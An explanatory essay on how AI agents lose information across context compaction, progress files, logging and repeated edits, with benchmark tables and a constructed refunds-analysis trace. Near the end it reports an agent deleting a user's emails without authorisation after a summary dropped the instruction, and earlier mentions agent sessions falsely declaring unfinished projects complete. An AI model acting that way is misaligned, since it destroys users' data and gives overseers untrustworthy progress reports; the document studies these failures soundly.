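| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | BFCL | 37.4 | 34.4 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | BFCL | 40.5 | 40.3 |
| Li and colleagues | R1-Distill-14B | BFCL | 4.9 | 0.9 |

The developers' figures all favour keeping the reasoning. Both companies tested their own models while recommending their own interfaces, and neither gives a margin of error for its scores, though OpenAI calls its gains statistically significant. The 23-point difference on Tau²-Bench is too large to dismiss for these reasons, but the 2.2-point difference on SWE-bench Verified could easily be noise.

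OpenAI's puzzle-game test produced a bigger change. The benchmark's official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and used compaction, which replaces older context with a summary but can introduce errors. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score, which compares how efficiently the model and human players act, rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, with about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI noticed that the model spent less time thinking before each move once it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch. Because OpenAI made both changes at once, the scores don't show how much of the gain came from keeping the reasoning and how much from the summaries.

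Li and colleagues found that five of the eight models changed by about three points or less in either direction, but Baichuan-M2-32B almost stopped working without its earlier reasoning. In one task, it made four calls and reached the right state when its reasoning was present, but made only one call and gave up when it was absent. All its earlier calls and their results were still in the window, so missing facts are unlikely to explain the failure. Li and colleagues suggest that earlier reasoning keeps such a model following its own line of thought. These models may also have learned to rely on having their reasoning in the history, and so behave oddly when it is missing.

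Training could explain much of the pattern. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.6 with reasoning carried over between turns, and MiniMax trained M2 on records in which reasoning alternates with tool use. MiniMax's *Aligning to What?* tells developers that M2's "context is its memory" and that they must keep the thinking steps. The standard template for Qwen3 removes earlier reasoning, and the three Qwen3 models did about as well without it. Testing this explanation would require training two copies of one model, one with its reasoning kept and one without, and none of these experiments did that.

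Other results are mixed. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning improved Qwen3-8B by about 3 to 5 percent on BFCL. If that means percentage points, it conflicts with Li and colleagues, whose 95 percent interval for the effect of deleting the reasoning on the same model runs from a loss of 2.2 points to a gain of 3.2. If it means a proportional improvement, the gain on a score of about 35 is only one or two points, and the results are compatible. *DeepTool* (2026) compares two variants of its own system and reports that keeping the reasoning helped on all seven benchmarks.

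In conversation, however, keeping the earlier reasoning often lowered results. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) tested Qwen3.8-Flash on social role-play, emotional support, persuading people to donate and bargaining over prices. The average result fell on the first three tasks and rose only in bargaining.

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, separated two ways reasoning can help an agent. Writing it gives the model more computation before it acts, and the text, if kept, serves as notes to consult later. In their task, an agent moves files but must leave locked ones alone. Occasional messages state that a particular file's lock has switched, but not whether the file is now locked. The agent can always work this out, because the context window contains the starting state and every message since.

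Without any reasoning, 22.8 percent of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one. The rate was about 1.9 percent when the model reasoned before each command but the reasoning was then discarded, and keeping the reasoning lowered it only to about 1.4 percent. Keeping all of the reasoning helped more in episodes twice as long, where it cut the rate from 4.6 to 1.7 percent. Keeping earlier reasoning also helped when the model had to act without fresh reasoning.

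Old notes can mislead, however. Mouseli and Moayedi took 75 cases in which the model's last note correctly said that a file was unlocked, then added a message saying that its lock had switched. Acting without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 31 cases when it had its notes, but in only 10 when it didn't. With both notes and fresh reasoning, it still moved the file in 21. Like a speed marker left over from the previous landing, the note's meaning is still clear, but it no longer depends on the current state of what it describes.

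### Progress files and version history

Some tasks are too long for one context window, regardless of how the scaffold handles reasoning. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares such an agent to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. Each agent session begins with an empty context window, so Anthropic had each one leave files for the next.

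The first session, which gets special instructions, turns a short request, such as building a copy of the messaging program Slack, into a set of files. A conference page from AI Engineer lists a progress file, a project setup script, a Git repository, and a list of features with flags showing which ones pass their tests. Git is a program that stores successive versions of files. Each version, called a commit, has a short message and a link to the previous one, so anyone can see what changed or go back to an earlier state.

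Later sessions repeat a cycle, which Seven Mental's *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a summary in Chinese, sets out as follows:

1. The agent reads the progress file and the Git log to find out where the work stands.
2. It picks one feature from the list and writes the code for it.
3. It tests the feature in a running copy of the application, as a user would.
4. It commits the new code and updates the progress file.

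The cycle is meant to prevent two failures. Without it, an agent tended to attempt the whole project in one session and run out of context, leaving half-finished work that the next session couldn't make sense of. In other runs, a later session saw how much had already been done and declared the unfinished project complete.

The agent re-encodes its conclusions as prose in the progress file, and the scaffold turns that prose back into tokens in the next window. Everything else in the first window is lost, apart from the code and the flags. The progress file is only as accurate as the session that wrote it, but the next session can check it against the code. If the file lists login as working and the latest commit contains no login code, something has gone wrong. Pilots can make a similar check using the open booklet in the MD-80 cockpit.

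The file format also affected how well the arrangement worked. According to AI Engineer, Anthropic's team wrote the feature list in JSON, a strict format for structured data, rather than Markdown, a looser format for ordinary documents, because its models were less likely to overwrite JSON. The account is a company's engineering advice about its own product, and it doesn't measure how much each file contributes. In March 2026, Anthropic described a later version that had separate agents for planning, building and evaluating but still used structured files to hand work from one session to the next.

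### Showing an agent the state of its own context

With progress files, the developer decides in advance what to save. An agent could instead decide during a run what to keep in the context window and what to put aside, but it would need to know how full the window is. Xu and colleagues tested whether models know this by pausing agents partway through a task and asking them to estimate the number of tokens in their context. The median error ranged from 43 percent of the true size for Gemini 3 Flash to 84 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

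VISTA divides the context into numbered blocks and adds a dashboard that shows the agent each block's size in tokens, how recent it is, and whether it is in the window or in storage. The dashboard also shows how much room is left. The agent can archive a block, which replaces it with a short summary and a file path, and can later read the exact original from that file. If the context exceeds the limit, the scaffold disables all other tools until the agent has made room.

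Xu and colleagues give a simple argument for keeping the originals. Suppose the history consists of *N* blocks of *k* random bits each, the window holds only *B* bits, and the agent later has to reproduce one block chosen at random. If it has kept nothing outside the window, its chance of getting the block right is at most

*B*/(*Nk*) + 1/*k*

With a hundred blocks of 1,000 bits and room for 10,000, that is about 10 percent. An agent with an archive can always succeed if the file paths and one recovered block fit in the window. The bound describes the worst case, because real evidence is less random and a good summary can shorten it a great deal. It best fits tasks where the agent needs an exact value, such as an order number, that nobody could have predicted would matter.

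The main test of VISTA was LOCA-Bench, a set of 75 long office-style tasks, with Gemini 3 Flash as the model and a limit of 128,000 tokens. A plain agent loop solved 17 tasks, Claude Code's scaffold solved 32, and VISTA solved 38. VISTA without its dashboard solved 28, even though the agent could still archive blocks and read them back. Without the dashboard, the agents archived blocks 255 times across the whole test and retrieved them 57 times. With it, they archived 69 times and retrieved 105 times, so they seem to have made more use of the blocks they archived.

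Without recovery but with the dashboard, VISTA solved 34 of 75 tasks, four fewer than the full system, a difference that could be chance. Recovery made a clearer difference on BrowseComp-Plus, where agents answer questions by searching a large collection of documents. The full system got 58 percent right, compared with 50 percent without the dashboard and 43 percent without recovery. VISTA's advantage over the plain loop also depended on how much material the agent had to handle. In the version of LOCA-Bench with the least material, VISTA scored 86.7 percent and the plain loop scored 84.0 percent, a difference of two tasks.

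Some models do react to a filling window even when nothing shows them how full it is. *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would finish tasks too early as it approached its limit. Anthropic responded by adding resets, which clear the window and start again from a handover. Sonnet 4.5 also made the largest errors in the size test by Xu and colleagues, so it may have been reacting to a poor estimate of its remaining room. Anthropic uses the episode to warn that a scaffold contains assumptions about a model's weaknesses that go out of date as models improve.

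## One task traced from request to report

The run that follows is a constructed example with one deliberate fault, short enough to show every state in full. Real agent logs would overwhelm readers with technical detail. Hutchins gave a stylised account of the cockpit because he saw no way to avoid the same problem when presenting real observations to people who don't fly.

A company keeps its refund records in two files, one for each quarter, with 104 records in the first and 132 in the second. Each record has a number, a date, a region and an amount in whole dollars. A user asks an agent: "Which region's refunds grew most between the first and second quarters? Read the customer comments too, and write me a paragraph for Monday's finance meeting." The correct totals, which the user hasn't seen, are these:

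| Region | First quarter | Second quarter | Increase in dollars | Increase in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1,240 | 1,612 | 372 | 30 |
| South | 860 | 1,204 | 344 | 40 |
| West | 2,050 | 2,460 | 410 | 20 |

Ranking the regions by percentage growth gives exactly the opposite order from ranking them by increase in dollars. South grew fastest but had the smallest increase in dollars, while West had the largest.

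### The run with a script

The agent has tools that list files, read a file, write a file and run Python code. The model asks for a list of the folder and then for the first refunds file. To save space, the reading tool returns only the first five lines and a count of the rest:

```
refund_id,date,region,amount
1001,2026-01-02,West,45
1002,2026-01-02,North,32
1003,2026-01-03,South,38
1004,2026-01-05,West,51
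[100 more lines]
```

The context window now contains the column names and four of the 236 records. The model writes a script and sends it as the argument of a tool call:

```python
import csv
from collections import defaultdict

def totals(path):
    t = defaultdict(int)
    for row in csv.DictReader(open(path)):
        t[row["region"]] += int(row["amount"])
    return t

q1 = totals("refunds_q1.csv")
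q2 = totals("refunds_q2.csv")
growth = {r: (q2[r] - q1[r]) / q1[r] for r in q1}
top = max(growth, key=growth.get)
print(f"{top} grew most in percentage terms ({growth[top]:.0%})")
```

The user didn't say how to measure growth. The line that begins with `growth` divides each region's increase by its first-quarter total, so "grew most" now means the largest percentage growth.

The script also assumes that the records outside the preview are formatted like the four inside it, which is true in this run. If the second file had no column called `amount`, Python would stop and the error message would reach the model. But if a second-quarter record were marked "south" in lower case, the script would add it to a separate total that it never uses, and South's growth would come out too low without any warning.

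After getting the result, the model saves a note and reads the customer comments, which nearly fill the context window. The scaffold then compacts the context, and the model writes the paragraph from what remains.

| Step | Medium | Exact form | What produced it | Kept | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | Text in the context window | "Which region's refunds grew most…" | The user typed it and the scaffold put it in the window | The user's full wording | Nothing, though the wording doesn't specify money or percent |
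| 2. File listing | Tool output | `refunds_q1.csv`, `refunds_q2.csv`, `comments/` | The listing tool, at the model's request | Names | Contents |
| 3. Preview | Tool output | The header, four records and "[100 more lines]" | The reading tool | Column names and four records | The other 100 records in the file |
| 4. Script | Argument of a structured tool call | The code above | The model | File names, column names and one meaning of "grew most" | The other meaning |
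| 5. Variables | Memory of the running program | `q1`: North 1240, South 860, West 2050; `q2`: North 1612, South 1204, West 2460; `growth`: 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 | Python, from both files | Six totals and three growth rates | Record numbers, dates and single amounts |
| 6. Printed line | Tool output | "South grew most in percentage terms (40%)" | The script printed it and the scaffold copied it into the window | The leading region, the measure and the rate | All six totals and the other two rates |
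| 7. Note | The file `notes.md` | "Refunds: South grew most." | The model, through the writing tool | The region | "In percentage terms" and the 40% |
| 8. Compaction | Summary text | "Refunds compared: South grew most. Comments read: most concern late deliveries. To do: the paragraph." | A model call that the scaffold made when the window was nearly full | The region, the main complaint and the remaining work | The measure and most of the comments |
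| 9. New context window | Text in the context window | The system prompt, the user's request and the summary | The scaffold | These three texts, word for word | The preview, the script, the printed line and the full comments |
| 10. Report | The model's final message | "South had the largest increase in the amount of money refunded." | The model | The region | Nothing, but the model added a measure, and it is the wrong one |

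The note at step 7 is the first state that leaves out "in percentage terms". Like "thirty two eight" in the cockpit, "South grew most" is clear only to someone who knows what was left out. The omission does no harm at first, because the printed line is still in the window and anyone who reads both can tell what "most" means. The new window at step 9 has the sentence but not the printed line, along with a request for a paragraph that people in finance will read. The model writes the paragraph about money, and the report credits South with the largest increase when it had the smallest.

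The information was still recoverable at step 10, because both refunds files were on disk and a second script could have quickly checked the claim. But the summary listed the comparison as finished and gave no sign that anything was missing. The model could also have written "South grew most" in the report, which would have passed the ambiguity on to the finance meeting.

Sentry's *Debugging our AI search assistant with agent tracing* describes a similar, real fault. Sentry sells error-monitoring software, and its assistant turns plain-English questions into queries in the company's own search language. When a question involved a custom numerical field, such as the number of items in a shopping cart, the query ran but found nothing. The team followed the trace to the system prompt, which software had assembled partly from the result of an earlier tool call. The prompt listed such fields by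 name alone, but the search language needs a longer expression that contains the name and states that the field is a number. One re-encoding had dropped the data type, so the assistant wrote queries in the wrong form.

After Sentry's engineers fixed this, the same question returned the right data. This is a company's account of its own product, but the successful rerun is good evidence that the engineers had found the cause. They could find it only because their log contained the full system prompt.

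### The run without a script

Suppose the agent has the same request but no tool for running code. The reading tool returns both files in full, and all 236 records enter the context window. The model then works out the totals in writing. For South in the first quarter, it might begin "38, plus 41 is 79, plus 29 is 108" and continue until it reaches 860.

The model has to compute six totals, one for each region in each quarter. Adding *n* numbers takes *n* − 1 additions, so 236 records in six groups take 230 additions. The model then has to do three subtractions and three divisions to get the growth rates, and pick the largest. If it makes no mistakes, it also arrives at South and 40 percent.

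| Operation | With a script | Without a script |
|---|---|---|
| Decide what "grew most" means | The model, before it has seen any totals | The model, before or after it has the totals |
| Match each record to its region and quarter | The program | The model, 236 times |
| Keep its place in the files | The program's loop | The model, by looking back through the text |
| Add up the amounts | The program | The model, in 230 written additions |
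| Work out and compare the growth rates | The program | The model |
| Use exact file names, column names and Python syntax | The model | Not needed, apart from the file names in the reading calls |
| Report the result with its measure | The model, from one printed line | The model, from its own written work |

Hutchins compares flying with and without speed markers in the same way, and he too imagined the version without markers rather than observing it. In the refunds task, the model writes a script to do the addition instead of adding the numbers itself. Its ability to add is unchanged, but writing the script is a different task that can fail in different ways.

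A mistake in the written sums affects some answers more than others. The average refund is about $40. If the model skips one $40 record from West's second quarter, West's calculated increase falls from $410 to $370, and North, with $372, wrongly appears to have the largest dollar increase. South's lead in percentage growth is safer. If the model skips two $40 records from South's second quarter, South's calculated growth is still 30.7 percent, just ahead of North's, although a report that gave that figure would be wrong. Skipping a third would lower it to 26 percent and put North first.

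The written version also has the advantage that all six totals are in the context window when the model writes its note, and they show that West's increase is the largest in dollars. The script kept the totals only as variables, which disappeared when the program ended. One more line of code would have printed them and given the model the same chance to notice that the two measures give different answers.

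In both versions, the measure can still be lost after that. A model that has added up every record correctly can still write "South grew most" in its note, and compaction can then remove the work that explained it. The final report could contain the same wrong sentence in both runs, even though the model did very different work in each.

### Building a trace from a real run

A developer who wants to trace a real run has to plan for it, because much of the material is hard to recover afterwards. The first four steps of this procedure are done while the agent is running, and the rest after it has finished.

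1. Save the input of every model call exactly as the scaffold sent it, including the system prompt and the descriptions of tools. Save the full output, the model's version and the settings for random sampling too.
2. For every tool call, save the arguments and the result. If the scaffold shortened the result before passing it on, save both versions. The trace needs the shortened one to show what the model could read, and the full one to show what it missed.
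3. Save a copy of the working folder before and after each tool call, or commit each change to Git. With a script and its input files, an analyst can recover the variables later by running the script again with extra print statements.
4. At each compaction, save the old context, the summary and the new context, and record what wrote the summary.
5. Choose the words or figures in the final output that need explaining. In the refunds report, "South" and "the amount of money" have different histories, so each needs its own trace.
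6. Work backwards. For each state, list every earlier state it could have come from before deciding which one it did come from. After a model call, the candidates are everything in the input, along with whatever the model could supply from its weights.
7. Look for details that separate the candidates, such as an odd spelling, a rounded figure or a value that occurs in only one place.
8. Label each link in the trace as recorded, inferred or open.

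A link is recorded if ordinary software made the copy or did the calculation, and the analyst can repeat it from the saved files. It is inferred if a model call stands between the two states and one source fits clearly better than the others. If several sources fit about equally well, the link is open. For the run with the script, the labels would be:

| Link | Other possible sources | Label |
|---|---|---|
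| Records to totals | None, since the same script and files give the same totals | Recorded |
| Totals to printed line | None | Recorded |
| Printed line to "South" in the note | A guess by the model | Inferred |
| Note to "South grew most" in the summary | The printed line, which begins with the same three words | Open |
| Summary to "South" in the report | `notes.md`, but the log shows no call to read it; a guess by the model | Inferred |
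| Request to "the amount of money" in the report | The model's general habits in writing about refunds | Open |

Because it is unclear whether the summary drew on the note, telling the model to write fuller notes might not have kept the measure in the summary. The note was the first to omit the measure, but the printed line was still in the window during compaction, and the model may have shortened that line a second time without using the note.

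An inferred link shows only that one source is the best candidate. To find out whether the model used it, someone has to change that source and rerun the step.

### What ordinary logs omit

Many developers now record their agents' runs in formats from OpenTelemetry, an open project that sets common standards for recording what software does. A single operation, such as a model call or a tool call, is recorded as a span, with its start and end times and a set of labelled facts. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists the facts that belong in each span for a generative model. For a model call, they include the names of the model and its provider, the number of input and output tokens, and the reason the model stopped.

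OpenTelemetry advises against recording the instructions, messages and model output unless the user opts in, because they are often large and may contain sensitive information. The arguments and results of tool calls are also opt-in. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* applies the same rule to the chat history and system instructions of a whole agent. It also provides an identifier for linking the calls in one conversation, but only when the software has one available.

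A default log of the refunds run would therefore list the model calls and tool calls with their names, times and token counts, but it would not contain the words "South" or "in percentage terms". An analyst might guess that compaction had taken place, because the number of input tokens would suddenly fall.

Opting in fills many of these gaps, but the recorded text may still differ from what the model received. OpenTelemetry allows software to filter or truncate messages before recording them, and allows a developer's own code to modify them first. For production systems with large or sensitive records, it advises storing the text elsewhere and putting only a reference to it in the span. The conventions don't yet define a standard format for that reference.

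Even then, some states never reach the log. A tool call's span has fields for the arguments and the result, so if an agent runs a saved script that rewrites ten files and prints "done", the span may contain only the script's name and the word "done". The script's variables are missing unless it prints them. OpenTelemetry names eight operations, including chat, retrieval and running a tool, but not compaction. A call that summarises the context would therefore probably appear as another chat, with no sign that its output replaced everything before it.

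These details come from an outdated edition. OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions*, the old entry page, now contains only a notice that the conventions have moved to their own repository. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, dates the move to June 2026 and reports that the new repository had no official release by 21 August. The new edition has more named operations, including planning and work with memory. Recording content is still opt-in. Wang adds that the conventions can't expose a model's hidden reasoning or any step that developers haven't set up to be recorded.

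What gets recorded also depends on where a company does the recording. Many companies send all their model calls through a gateway, a server between their agents and the model providers. A gateway can log every call, but Wang, whose company sells one, points out that it can't monitor tools that run on the agent's own machine. In the refunds run, it would record the script as part of the model's output and the printed line as part of the next input. It would miss the variables and any change to a file that the model didn't write out in a tool call.

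Snowflake's *Add telemetry to your agent harness* explains how to combine a gateway's records with spans from Claude Code itself. On Snowflake's gateway, the setting that accepts the agent's spans is off by default, and recording full requests and responses is a further option. Snowflake says the combined records can show, for example, why a session cost four times more than usual or which command took up 60 percent of an agent's time. Token counts and timings go a long way towards answering such questions, but tracing information requires the text itself. Snowflake also reports that teams often keep only a sample of their agents' records, or discard some, to save money. Snowflake has a storage product to sell, but the cost is real because agents produce longer records than most software.

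Recording is getting easier to set up. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that Anthropic began a public beta in October that sends OpenTelemetry traces from its platform to the monitoring tools its customers already use. OpenTelemetry acknowledges in *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) that adding such tracing to a new agent framework still takes substantial engineering time. The project has been testing whether a team of agents can do much of this work while engineers review the plan and the code.

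Even with better coverage, the analyst would still have to work out which state came from which. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) surveys research on provenance in agents, including systems that do part of this work. One builds a graph of a run and checks whether the sensitive arguments of a tool call derive from sources the developer doesn't trust. According to the survey, work remains to be done on joining the history of tool calls, the evidence for each claim, and the changes to files and other external states in one record. In the refunds run, such a record would have linked the claim about money to the printed line about percentages, so a reader could see that they don't match.

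## What is lost when information changes form

In the refunds run, the unit of measurement was left out of a short note, and the final report had the wrong one. Researchers have studied such changes on a larger scale by re-encoding texts many times in succession and comparing the final versions with the originals.

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate short English texts into another language and back a hundred times. One news item was about a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell off his lorry on a bend and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. After ten round trips through Thai, the story was about a bus that was fined $50,000 because a rock had come off it. After a hundred, it was about an explosion and a small car that received $50,000 in compensation for a collision with a rock.

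This example shows four kinds of change. The driver has disappeared, which is an omission. The figure 50,000 remains through every translation, but it changes from the value of a car to a fine and then to compensation, and from pounds to dollars. This is distortion, because the same figure now stands for something else. The explosion is an addition, and a plausible one in a story about a road accident. The story has also lost its source, since nothing in the last version shows that it went through two hundred translations.

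An agent's records can lose the reason for a decision in the same way they can lose a source. A progress file might keep the instruction "use the old payment library" but not the explanation that the new one fails on one customer's server. In the next session, the agent can follow the instruction but has no way to determine when it stops applying.

Users often want information left out. Someone who asks for the average of four hundred figures doesn't want the figures as well. Leaving information out does harm when a later step needs it.

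### What a later step can restore

Information theory sets a limit on repair. Let *X* be a fact about the task, *Y* a record of it, and *Z* anything that a person or program produces from *Y* alone. The mutual information *I*(*X*; *Y*) measures, in bits, how much knowing *Y* reduces uncertainty about *X*. The data processing inequality states that

*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*)

The proof takes one line. There are two ways to split up what *Y* and *Z* together carry about *X*:

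*I*(*X*; *Y*, *Z*) = *I*(*X*; *Z*) + *I*(*X*; *Y* | *Z*) = *I*(*X*; *Y*) + *I*(*X*; *Z* | *Y*)

The last term is the information *Z* adds about *X* once *Y* is known, and it is zero because *Z* came from *Y* alone. *I*(*X*; *Y* | *Z*) can't be negative, so *I*(*X*; *Z*) can't be larger than *I*(*X*; *Y*).

Suppose one of eight equally likely servers has failed. A log that names the server carries three bits about which one it was. A summary that says only "one of the four servers in Frankfurt" carries one bit, and a report written from that summary alone can carry at most one bit. If the report names one of those four servers anyway, it will look as precise as the log but be right only one time in four.

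A language model never works from its input alone, because its weights also shape the output. With *W* for the weights, the limit becomes

*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*, *W*)

How much a model's weights help it recover a lost fact depends on the fact. If a summary misspells the capital of Mongolia, the model can correct it, because the name was in its training text. A pilot who hears "thirty two eight" supplies the missing 1 in much the same way. But the weights contain no record of a server that failed this morning. They may help the model interpret an abbreviation in the summary, or guess that the oldest server is the most likely to fail. When the weights don't help, the model can only leave a gap or fill it with something plausible.

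A tool call can lift the limit by recovering information the summary left out. If the log is still on disk, the agent can reread it and no longer has to write the new report from the summary alone. So the harm from a poor summary depends a great deal on what other records still exist.

### How losses add up

Suppose every re-encoding keeps 98 percent of the facts in a document. After 20 steps, the expected share is

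0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

If each fact in a document has a 98 percent chance of surviving each step, about a third of the facts will be lost after twenty steps, though few readers would notice the loss at any one step. This calculation assumes that the chance stays the same whatever happened at earlier steps, and that lost facts never return. The steps might not be independent. If only the footnotes are likely to be lost, the first step may remove them and the next nineteen may do no further damage. An early mistake could also make later ones more likely, and then less than 67 percent of the facts would survive.

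Some of the translation results by Mohamed and colleagues fit the fragile-footnote pattern. They varied the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks tokens other than the most likely one. With the temperature near zero, the text lost a few facts in the first two rounds of translation into French and back, then hardly changed, probably because the nearly deterministic model had reached a version that translates back into itself. At the highest setting, the text kept getting worse.

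In the study's hardest chain, each round translated the text through four other languages, with two models sharing the work. About 5 percent of the facts in the tenth version matched the original, compared with 4 percent in the hundredth, so nearly all the damage was done by the tenth version. The models were small, with seven or eight billion weights, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

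*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models, including several of the strongest available early in 2026, on documents from 52 kinds of work. Each task pairs an edit with its reverse. For example, the model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back in date order in a fresh session. A perfect model would restore the original ledger. A program written for each kind of document compares the contents of the result with those of the original, so changing 200 grams of butter to 0.2 kilograms doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 grams lowers it a lot.

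The models did ten such round trips in a row, or 20 edits. The table shows the results for five of the models. The fourth column is the first round trip's score raised to the tenth power, a projection that assumes every round trip did as much damage as the first. The last column gives the share of runs in which at least one round trip lowered the score by ten points or more.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Projected score after 20 edits | Runs with a large drop |
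|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 72 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 55 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 56 | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 64.1 | 39 | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 48.3 | 41 | 72% |

All five models lost less than projected, so the damage slowed as the runs went on. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 had almost the same score after two edits but were 16 points apart after twenty, so the result of one step is a poor predictor of the result of a long series.

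Laban and colleagues found that a few large drops caused about 80 percent of the loss, although the averages make it look gradual. Most of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had no large drop. A user of such a system is more likely to get back a nearly intact document or a badly damaged one than one that has degraded evenly.

Weaker models mostly deleted material, while the strongest mostly kept the right number of entries but got their contents wrong. These errors are harder to spot because counting the entries won't reveal them. *WordEval* (2026) has similar results for a newer model making a single edit. Of 59 valid but incorrect Word documents that Claude Opus 5 produced, 23 had the requested element with a wrong setting, such as the wrong style of footnote numbering, and only seven lacked an element.

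The results also varied with the material. Seventeen of the 19 models kept Python code essentially intact through all 20 edits. GPT-5.4's final score was 91.4 with documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 with documents of about 10,000. Removing unrelated files from its input raised its final score from 71.5 to 77.8.

Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* calls the benchmark a stress test and adds that commercial systems can reduce the damage with checks and specialised tools. That is reasonable, although the post doesn't give figures for the reduction. The method also doesn't show whether an error came from an edit or from its reversal, and few people ask for an edit in order to undo it. The 25 percent average loss for the three best models is therefore a warning about long chains of unchecked edits and doesn't predict what will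 happen to an ordinary document.

### Hiding old results or summarising them

A scaffold can shorten a long history by summarising it or by replacing old tool results with placeholders. A placeholder removes the whole result but shows where it was. A summary keeps some of the content, though it can distort what it keeps and hide that anything is missing.

*The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. The agent that hid old results kept all its reasoning and tool calls but could see only the last ten results. The agent that summarised kept its last ten rounds in full and condensed older ones 21 at a time. The table gives the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task.

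| Model | Full history | Old results hidden | Old rounds summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

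Both methods cut the cost by about half in most cases, and summaries showed no consistent advantage. Most differences in success were smaller than the margin of error, about four points either way. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, which did worse with either method and worst with summaries.

Summaries also made some runs longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning averaged 52 rounds with summaries and 44 with hidden results. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect that a summary obscures signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop. They also warn that programming suits hiding results, the simpler method, because tool results make up about 84 percent of the tokens in a typical round. An agent can usually reopen a file if it needs the hidden text.

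*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on longer tasks, such as reproducing a research paper's experiments or rebuilding a program from its documentation. It compared ordinary summaries with four variations. In one, the scaffold also cleared old tool results, and in another it also saved the full history to a file. None of the four beat ordinary summaries by more than the margin of error.

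Compacting early or late made no measurable difference for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on the paper-reproduction test with compaction at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 with compaction at 260,000 or more. Removing the written reasoning before the summary lowered GPT-5.4's score on the same test from 0.59 to 0.43 but did not lower Opus 4.6's. These figures are rough because they come from only three papers, with two runs of each.

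Salle and colleagues attribute the small effects to the agent's code and results being on disk, where the agent can reread most of what a summary leaves out.

### Instructions that exist only in the conversation

The user's instructions may not be saved on disk. In the program-rebuilding task, the first message tells the agent to write an original implementation and not to copy the original program or use the internet. After compaction, the agent still has these rules only if the summary repeats them. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth.

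Salle and colleagues found a similar pattern in recorded sessions between real users and programming agents. Compaction dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. A scaffold that always resends the first message keeps the rules in that message. Lindenbauer's test used such a scaffold, so it couldn't have detected these losses.

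This failure may already have caused someone to lose emails. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites accounts by Yue (2026) and Chandonnet (2026) of an incident in which an agent deleted emails that were then lost. The paper gives no details of the incident but bases an experiment on it, with a summarising prompt chosen to match. An agent running gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, had to suggest emails to delete but not act until the user told it to. After compaction, a scripted message told the agent to continue but didn't authorise any deletions.

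In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction but deleted emails in 30 sessions afterwards. The summary kept the user's instruction in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8 percent), compared with 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary lost the instruction (37 percent).

Wang and colleagues then repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, with the same summaries and mailboxes. The number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13, which is good evidence that the missing instruction was part of the cause, but probably not all of it. In one session they describe, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam, and repeating the instruction doesn't correct that change. The experiment shows that compaction can produce this kind of failure, but it can't establish what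 happened in the original incident.

They also inserted 15 different constraints into long chats, tool-using sessions and research runs. The summaries kept 17 percent of them on average. Retention varied widely by setting, from 6.7 to 98 percent for GPT-5.4-mini. Summaries of shorter histories kept more, about 90 percent for tool-using sessions of 10,000 tokens. Many of the long histories were unrelated conversations joined together, which may make a single instruction easier to lose. But in 126 cases where the constraint came from a real software issue, no method kept more than 28.6 percent.

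### Rules that outlast their reasons

Rule files protect instructions from compaction because the scaffold can reload them every session. However, an instruction can then outlast the reason for it. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) studied his own repository of job applications, language notes and deadlines, which three AI agent tools edited daily for six weeks. When an agent made a mistake that might recur, he added a written rule or an automatic check. The rule text grew from 4,921 to 17,366 words in 18 days. After he cut it by a third, it started growing again.

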